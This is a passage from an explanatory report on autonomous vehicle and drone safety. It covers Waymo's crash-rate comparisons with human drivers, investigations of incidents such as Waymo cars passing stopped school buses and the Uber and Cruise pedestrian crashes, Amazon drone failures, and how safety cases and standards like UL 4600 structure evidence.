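| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
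| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The last two columns nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the places where its cars drive most, many of them dense city streets.

Waymo's approach is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on the location adjustment. The national total depends on it too, because San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 expected serious crashes. Waymo estimates that its injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate. With the IIHS benchmark, raised by the same correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 64%. Waymo's rate is lower under both benchmarks, but the exact size of the reduction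 is much less certain.

Results for single cities and rare crash types are even less certain. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The study also found that Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ranged from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger dataset is more informative about cyclists.

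### Insurance claims and the choice of human driver

Insurance claims measure safety without relying on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 3.8 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. A later study of more than 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

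In the later study, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This helps answer critics who, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argue that comparing new, sensor-covered cars with an average fleet of older cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking.

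Not all of those newer cars had automatic braking, but the technology could explain only a small part of Waymo's result anyway. Waymo notes that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore reduce total crashes by about an eighth.

The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with average drivers and with good ones as equally legitimate. Comparing the software with average drivers shows whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, while comparing it with good drivers shows whether it drives as well as a person can. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

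Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. Witherite Law Group, a firm that represents injured people, cites an unnamed study in which Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. This is weak evidence, since Waymo does not run its service in New York and crash rates vary greatly between cities. If the study used Waymo's own count of about three serious crashes, a ratio of 1.5 could also easily be due to chance.

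### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. According to Hawkins, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wrote in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers. The group argued that empty cars lower the injury rate regardless of how well the software drives.

In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in reportable crashes were empty. Only property was damaged in 25 of those 31 crashes (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) in which someone was aboard the Waymo.

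Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the reduction, but replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a good reply because airbag crashes fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. A rough calculation from the IIHS data also supports it. If crashes with empty Waymos had injured people as often as those with occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 81%.

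The campaign group also objected that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. That share rises when other kinds of crash become rarer, so it does not show that Waymo has a high rate of rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that rear-end crashes made up 30% of Waymo's reportable crashes and 31% of human drivers', so the group's figure probably includes many minor bumps.

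Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger, so each passenger mile takes almost two miles of driving. Even with this extra driving, an 82% lower injury crash rate per vehicle mile would mean about 64% fewer injury crashes per trip than if passengers drove their own cars.

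The effect of robotaxis on a city's total crashes depends on which trips they replace. Zipper calculates that if robotaxis were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. Waymo replies that its crash rate is more than 80% lower. If Waymo replaced all human driving at a fifth of the crash rate, miles could grow fivefold before crashes rose, so Waymo is wrong to put the threshold at growth of just over 80%. But a Waymo trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds some risk however safe the car is.

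### Slow streets

Liu's objection that Waymo has mostly driven on slow urban streets applies more to the IIHS comparison than to Waymo's own comparison. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both benchmarks exclude motorways, but the IIHS benchmark includes many fast suburban roads.

Waymo's location adjustment deals with much of this problem by comparing its cars with people driving in the same small areas. It does not distinguish fast roads from quiet streets within an area, and it does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Leaving out time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may do more of its driving at night, when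 crash rates are higher.

Neither comparison supports a claim about motorways or snow. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless motorway service in November 2026. The cities in Waymo's data get little snow.

### Data that the company controls

Liu also objected that Waymo decides what to share. Waymo publishes its crash and location data and the human-driver figures behind its benchmark, so anyone can repeat the calculations. Federal rules require it to report the crashes, and NHTSA can act if reports are missing. However, Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly every crash description, and sometimes the whole text.

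Waymo's mileage is harder for outsiders to check. But Waymo would have had to overstate its driverless miles threefold to cancel out the IIHS result, which seems unlikely because the company also reports its trips and miles to California's regulator.

More seriously, crash data leave out other kinds of harm. Hawkins gives the example of a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such events rarely appear in the federal reports. Koopman, whom Infobae also quotes, warns that safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures.

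### Changing software and remote staff

The record pools many software versions, so its average could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo's last two updates allow a rough check. If the benchmark did not change between them, Waymo had about 28 injury crashes from April to June 2026, compared with about 160 for human drivers. Allowing for rounding, that is a reduction of 80% to 86%, about the same as over the whole record.

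Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about remote assistance, which she calls "human babysitting". Waymo replies that an outside audit found its remote-assistance programme consistent with industry practice.

The crash record measures the cars and the remote staff together. That is the right measure for passengers and pedestrians, who need to know how safe the whole service is, but it is less useful for predicting safety as the fleet grows. The journalist Junko Yoshida, quoted by Zipper, points out that outsiders do not know how many cars each remote worker supports. If that number doubled, the cars might wait longer for help, and the old record would be less useful for predicting crashes.

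### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and driverless lorries

Other companies' records do not allow the same comparison. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that American rules require companies to report crashes but most do not disclose their mileage. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's and Zoox's driverless services to draw any conclusion.

The IIHS study counted crashes for two other companies. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten reportable crashes through 2024, with or without a human driver aboard. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that closed in December 2024, had 50, including 41 in driverless operation. These counts mean little without mileage. Ten crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate over one million miles, but a quarter of it over ten million.

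The study does not cover Baidu, whose robotaxis operate mainly in China. Waymo's record is also a poor guide to driverless lorries, which do much of their driving on motorways and take much longer to stop than a car.

Crash rates from supervised driving, such as those for Tesla's driver-assistance system, do not show how safe the software would be without a driver. Suppose software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if uncorrected, and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100 of them. The car would crash once per million miles, a quarter of the human rate in the IIHS study. Without the driver, it would crash 100 times per million miles.

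The IIHS data suggest that human supervisors may have prevented some of the crashes their automated cars would have caused. Driverless Waymos were the striking vehicle in 11 of 64 reportable crashes, compared with 4 of 53 for automated cars with a supervisor aboard. The difference could be due to chance, and the second group includes cars from several companies.

Supervision can also create risks that a driverless car does not have. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers' attention drifts because monitoring an automated system is monotonous, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A supervised record could therefore be better or worse than a driverless one, and converting one into the other requires knowing how often the human intervened and what would have happened without those interventions.

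### The thin record for drones

Officials at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, told GAO in October 2024 that they had opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States since 2006. They attributed five of the incidents to collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

These numbers are low for a country where the FAA forecast more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, plus almost two million recreational ones. They are not enough to calculate an accident rate, because investigators do not examine every crash and there is no matching total of flight hours. The count also covers all kinds of drone, including many that a person flew by hand within sight, so the five collisions with crewed aircraft do not show how often autonomous delivery drones hit such aircraft.

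A useful drone record would include flight hours and every crash, forced landing and near miss. Delivery totals are a poor substitute for hours, because a two-minute flight to a nearby garden and a long flight to a rural hospital each count as one delivery.

Injury rates per delivery, unlike rates per flight hour, can be compared with those of the car journeys that drones replace. If each meal delivery would otherwise have required a person to drive three miles each way, a million deliveries by car would involve about 23 injury crashes at Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. If Wing's almost half a million deliveries had injured nobody, the zero-failure formula would put its injury rate below about six per million deliveries, clearly better than the rate for driving.

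The result changes if the drone replaces a van on a delivery round. A van that drives one mile per parcel would have only about four injury crashes per million deliveries, and Wing would need about 800,000 deliveries without an injury to match that. Both calculations require a complete public count of injuries and leave out the risk of a drone hitting a crewed aircraft.

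## What accident and defect investigations have found

Accident and defect investigations help explain why a fleet fails, which crash rates do not show. They are good at revealing mechanisms, missing requirements and causes that many vehicles share. They cannot show how often a fleet fails, because they start from failures that somebody noticed and rarely count the times the same situation ended well.

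In the United States, the NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, while NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation investigates whether a product has a safety defect. A defect leads to a recall, which for a robotaxi company usually means new software for cars it already owns. The company writes the recall report, so any cause it lists is the company's diagnosis.

### Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

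In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded the history of her movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Once a crash was imminent, the software delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in that time.

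Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A track test with a mannequin crossing mid-block could have exposed the software faults before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep the movement history and remove the delay, and left the Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

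In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The worst software failure came next, when the robotaxi misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was a fallback meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but it was dangerous in this case. Brat and Pai recommend verifying the fallback from every state in which it might start, which would have included one with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding the dragging from its first accounts.

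### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

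The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its buses. Its drivers had reported nothing, but the cameras had recorded Waymos repeatedly passing stopped buses since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove on. Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the school bus and drove the car on to clear the path.

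This failure would occur even if the sensors and the bus detector worked perfectly. One feature makes the car wait, another makes it move out of the way, and a change to a third part of the software upset the balance between them. Testing each feature alone would not reveal the conflict.

Crash data, including Waymo's injury rate, would not reveal this behaviour either, because Waymo reported no collisions from it. Waymo's scenario tests, which count collisions, could also miss it unless a simulated child was in the car's path. A simple rule check would have been more useful. It would require the car to stay still until the arm retracts, whatever else is on the road, and each new software release would have to pass it.

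Waymo's field monitoring detected what the company calls the first known event on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the fix reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

### More violations after the fix

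The incidents continued. The table gives the Austin district's running total for the school year.

| Date | Violations counted | Time since the fix reached every car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 days |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | 2 weeks |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | 8 weeks |

Five of the first 19 illegal passes of school buses happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software, but that cannot explain the later passes.

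In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

One of the later violations happened differently, after a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

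The November fix was meant to stop cars from moving off to avoid blocking a bus. Even if it worked as intended on 12 January, the car would still have passed the bus, because the error came from the person advising it. NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote assistance played in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped bus, in a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). One safeguard would be to let a remote agent tell a car to keep waiting, but not to proceed while the car's own cameras still show a stop arm. The car would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but that is less serious than passing a bus while children cross.

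The NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Then, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

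A recall query contains questions, not findings. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, which makes "most" hard to interpret. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the broad release and the completed fix, and 25 in the 18 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than a third. Closer attention from schools and police would also have raised the later count. The continued violations show that the fix did not fully solve the problem, but the query does not show that it made no difference.

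### What it takes to test a repair

Waymo's diagnosis of why its cars passed stopped school buses did not explain every recorded violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations in Atlanta since May 2025, the earliest about three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. That case needs another explanation, which suggests that cars could pass buses for more than one reason. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, though some of those may not have led to a citation in time for the recall report. Engineers should check whether a diagnosis explains every recorded failure before they test a repair.

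A repair also needs a test large enough to detect the failures that remain. Suppose the faulty software passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and the repair is supposed to reduce that to below one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 encounters without a violation, by the zero-failure formula. Even at one approach a minute, the four-hour car-park session would give only 240 approaches. With no violations, that would rule out only failure rates above about one in 80.

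The new software can be tested in simulation on thousands of recorded bus encounters. Waymo reported that it had validated the fix successfully but did not say how, and it began installing the fix only six days after deciding to deploy it. Simulating the car alone would have missed the remote agent's wrong answer, so the test has to include remote agents working with realistic pictures and under realistic time pressure.

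Waymo's fleet can provide enough school bus encounters. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle thousands a week. At 3,000 a week, 30,000 encounters would take ten weeks. But testing in service exposes children to any remaining faults. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school travel times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Waymo could have tested the repair during those hours with safety drivers aboard, which would have protected the children and still produced the data.

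Waymo responded to criticism by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, interprets this as asking people to overlook a known and avoidable danger because the overall record is good. He is right that the average does not address the complaint. The school district had asked about one rare situation, and the cars could have a serious fault in that situation even if their overall crash rate is low.

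The district's own comparison also doesn't account for a fleet meeting far more stopped buses than one driver does. Its assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98% of drivers who received one citation did not receive a second that term, while Waymo received 24 citations. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter, and NHTSA asked in its December letter how many stopped buses each car had met. Still, because Waymo's cars share software, a successful repair should correct all of them at once, whereas a citation corrects at most one human driver.

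Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. If the fleet had 3,000 encounters a week over 20 school weeks and every bus had a camera, zero citations would put the violation rate below about one in 20,000 encounters. NHTSA can check the actual number of encounters and how many buses had cameras.

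### One power cut stops many cars

Every car had the school-bus fault, but it appeared in one car at a time, whereas a power cut in San Francisco disrupted many Waymos at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a large part of the city, and traffic lights went dark across it. Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and the blockages held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article on the aggregator Head Topics that gives no official source for the figures.

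Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. They sent so many at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for replies.

A surge in questions from cars can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose 20 agents take 30 seconds over each question, so together they answer 40 a minute. If ten cars ask in a typical minute, each gets an agent immediately. If 400 ask in the same minute, the last waits ten minutes for an answer, even though the cars are as capable and the agents as fast as before.

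Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the queue of confirmation requests. Every car might pass that test, because an agent would be free to answer. The whole service needs to be tested with many simultaneous requests, as banks and telephone companies test their systems. City-wide power cuts are foreseeable in California, so this should have been required from the start. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less confirmation. This shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may be confused, so the change needs its own safety evidence.

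A thousand cars share remote assistance, and it is least available when most of them need it, so it is not an independent safeguard for each car.

### The speed before a child ran out

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and entered the Waymo's lane. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before its front right corner struck her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

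Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, perception and emergency braking both worked well, but it is still unclear whether the car drove appropriately in the seconds before she appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether it showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around.

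The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. A car's braking distance increases with the square of its speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance could have stopped completely in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, with the same braking from the same point, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the girl.

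This rough calculation does not prove that the car was driving carelessly, and many human drivers would have been going faster. Comparing the car with the attentive-driver model does not show whether 17 mph was too fast, because the model starts at the same speed. The missing requirement may be a rule about approach speed, such as requiring cars to slow near a school at drop-off time when parked or queuing vehicles block the view. Engineers could set that speed from the distance at which a child could first become visible. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause.

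### Flooded roads and closed motorways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had perceived the hazard, at least roughly, but its decision to continue was bad.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the gap had probably existed for years. The school-bus fault was different because a new release introduced it. Comparing each release with its predecessor can catch a new fault, but not a requirement that both versions lack. Finding the flood problem in advance required someone to ask what the car should do about deep water on a fast road, and then check that it did.

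Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't correct the faulty decision. Restricting service is a sensible first response because it can be done before the fault is diagnosed, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

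The construction-zone recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), shows how a quick restriction can miss part of the problem. On 11 April, one Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned motorway construction zone, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo limited motorway driving until it had added measures to help the cars better detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

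Waymo attributed the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. Better information about planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it helps much less when a car steers between cones to avoid something else. After the second group of incidents, Waymo again restricted motorway driving, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed motorway service on 25 June.

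The new software improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which gives the car more time to avoid a worker even if recognition partly fails.

All 13 incidents happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software were meeting the same signs and cones. They may therefore amount to only a few independent events when estimating how often Waymos enter construction zones. The clustering also means that later cars could have avoided the same stretch of road if the first car's error had triggered an immediate block on it.

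### Amazon's drones in the rain and at the crane

Drones have had similar common-cause failures. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones fell from about 200 feet within minutes of each other, in light rain, at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB records, a software update had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and it gave false height readings in the rain. The drones' software then registered each drone as landed and cut power to its propellers.

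An earlier model had switches underneath that closed when the drone touched the ground. Amazon left them off the MK30, and it disputes that they would have prevented the crashes. Either way, cutting the motors in the air is irreversible, so before doing so the software should require agreement from a second kind of sensor that rain does not affect in the same way. The important test was to fly in rain after any change to the lidar software. Amazon found the fault at a test site, but only after two drones crashed. It paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later, after changing the software.

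On 1 October 2025 two more MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. The NTSB and the FAA opened investigations. Amazon's own review found nothing wrong with the drones or their supporting technology, but the company added visual inspections of the landscape to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

A drone that flies into a crane has a functional insufficiency, even though Amazon may be correct that no part malfunctioned. A crane can appear after a company has surveyed a route, so either the survey must be very recent or the drone must detect the crane itself. The second collision suggests that a company should also be required to close a route to following drones after losing one, until it knows the cause.

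Inspecting the landscape will help less with objects that are hard to see. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone climbing out of a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, caught a propeller in an internet cable and made an emergency landing. Amazon had already named wires in 2019 as among the hardest things for its drones to detect.

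## Safety cases and independent audits

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they were also driving past stopped school buses. A safety case has to combine both facts with the test scores, proofs and simulations in one argument, so that a reviewer can see what each piece of evidence supports and what would follow if it were wrong.

### A small safety case for a robotaxi fleet

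Suppose a company wants to run 100 robotaxis in one district of a city, on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day and night but not in snow. Its top claim is that the fleet will have at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on the same streets, will not raise the risk to any group of road users, and will obey the traffic laws that protect people. No single test could establish all of this, so engineers split the claim into subclaims that evidence can support directly.

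| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The cars detect people early enough to avoid them | Miss rates and longest detection gaps on recorded drives, by weather and light | The recordings resemble the district |
| The cars respond well to other people's mistakes | Scenario tests against an attentive-driver model, and reactive simulation | Simulated road users behave like local ones |
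| The cars obey traffic law | Rule checks on every release, including stopped school buses | Engineers have listed every relevant rule |
| The cars respond safely to faults and to conditions they cannot handle | Faults introduced on a test track, and proofs of stopping distance | Monitors notice the fault or condition |
| Remote staff answer correctly and quickly | Trials in which all 100 cars ask for help at once | The mobile network keeps working |

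The company also has to justify why these five subclaims are enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, call such a justification a side claim. Here the side claim is that the company has found every important way the service could hurt someone, and it is probably the weakest part of the case. When Waymo checked its scenario list against 419 simulated collisions, a quarter of them matched nothing on the list.

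A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true. Suppose a reviewer finds only 12 pushchairs at dusk in the recorded drives. The detector may be good at finding them, but its overall miss rate is no longer convincing evidence of that. The company would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss, by the zero-failure formula, to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pushchairs at dusk. It could also make the cars slow down near crossings at dusk and rewrite the claim to match.

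A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an incident that would rebut the fourth subclaim. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene nobody had marked off with cones. The car entered the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A low crash rate would not remove this defeater, because the subclaim concerns how cars respond to conditions they can't handle. Zoox would have to change the software and test it in smoke, or find a reliable way to keep its cars away from fires.

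A drone company could build the same kind of case. One subclaim might be that its map of obstacles is current, and another that its drones can avoid every aircraft they are likely to meet. A newly erected crane, like the one two Amazon drones hit in Arizona, would make the first false. A police helicopter with its transmitter off could make the second false if the drones relied on ADS-B alone to detect other aircraft. Much less is public about drone companies' safety cases than about robotaxi companies'.

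### How engineers write the argument down

Many developers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle. A parallelogram below it holds the "strategy", which explains how the engineers split the goal, perhaps by type of hazard. Circles at the bottom, called "solutions", point to the evidence. Other symbols hold assumptions and context, such as the district's boundaries. The main alternative, claims-arguments-evidence, presents the same kinds of content using three types of node. Waymo instead writes its case as prose in tables.

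Neither notation makes weak evidence stronger. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain that safety arguments are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Their framework, from the American consultancy Edge Case Research, therefore attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. These indicators give warning in service that a claim may be false, despite the evidence that supported it before launch. In the small safety case, the company might assume that staff answer 99% of requests within ten seconds. If the share fell to 90%, the company could no longer rely on the fifth subclaim and might have to withdraw some cars until it found out why.

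### What the top claim should say

The example's top claim has three parts because a single total can hide a shift of risk onto one group. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, in a city where crashes kill 20 pedestrians and 80 other people a year, deaths under such a system would change to 40 pedestrians and 10 others.

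| Top claim | Result for this system |
|---|---|
| Better than the average human driver | Passes, with 50 deaths instead of 100 |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | Fails if such a driver would have avoided the extra pedestrian deaths |
| Positive risk balance | Passes on the total, but fails if the balance must hold for each group |
| No unreasonable risk | Depends on whether society accepts the shift |

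The comparison with average drivers is the easiest to check against crash records, but it does not account for who is hurt. The careful-driver standard is stricter and can apply to a single manoeuvre, such as passing a crossing. However, a regulator that applied it only to total deaths would still overlook who is hurt. If careful drivers would be involved in 60 deaths, including 12 pedestrian deaths, the automated cars would still do better overall.

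Positive risk balance became influential through a German government ethics commission in 2017. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the commission's recommendations also shaped the plan for ISO 5083. Developers usually express the balance as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars, which makes it almost the same as the first standard. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner want the target to cover injuries too, and to account for any extra risk to vulnerable road users. The system in the example would fail if the target limited that extra risk.

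The most common formal definition of safety is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's 2022 rules both use this notion, with human driving as the baseline. The definition is broad enough to justify rejecting the example system, but a developer could also cite it in the system's favour. NHTSA's practice is clearer. The agency looks for defects behind a pattern of harm and, as Koopman and Widen point out, has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall benefit. A fault that doubled pedestrian deaths would probably lead to a recall regardless of the total number of deaths.

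Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. When a system fails to meet a constraint, the developer can usually correct the fault, or keep the cars off streets with many pedestrians until it has done so. If the city in the example could only accept or refuse the system as it stood, the 50 additional deaths a year from refusing it would be a strong objection to this definition.

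Chance variation is a harder problem for limits set for individual groups. If a regulator tests ten groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. Crash counts for small groups are also very uncertain. To support a limit for cyclists, regulators therefore need tests of how the cars behave near cyclists as well as crash records.

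### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for developers of autonomous vehicles to produce a safety case that covers the vehicle, its supporting infrastructure and the company's processes. Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are long lists of things engineers should consider. It also covers the qualification of software tools and the company's safety culture.

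The standard strongly recommends adding up the risk from all hazards. Carmakers have traditionally judged each hazard separately, but many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If a developer accepted 1,000 hazards, each causing one injury crash per 100 million miles, the total would be ten per million miles, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

ISO/TS 5083 focuses on designing and testing the automated driving system. According to Mudunuri and colleagues, it adds risk criteria and validation metrics, and calls for several layers of verification, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They recommend using the two standards together.

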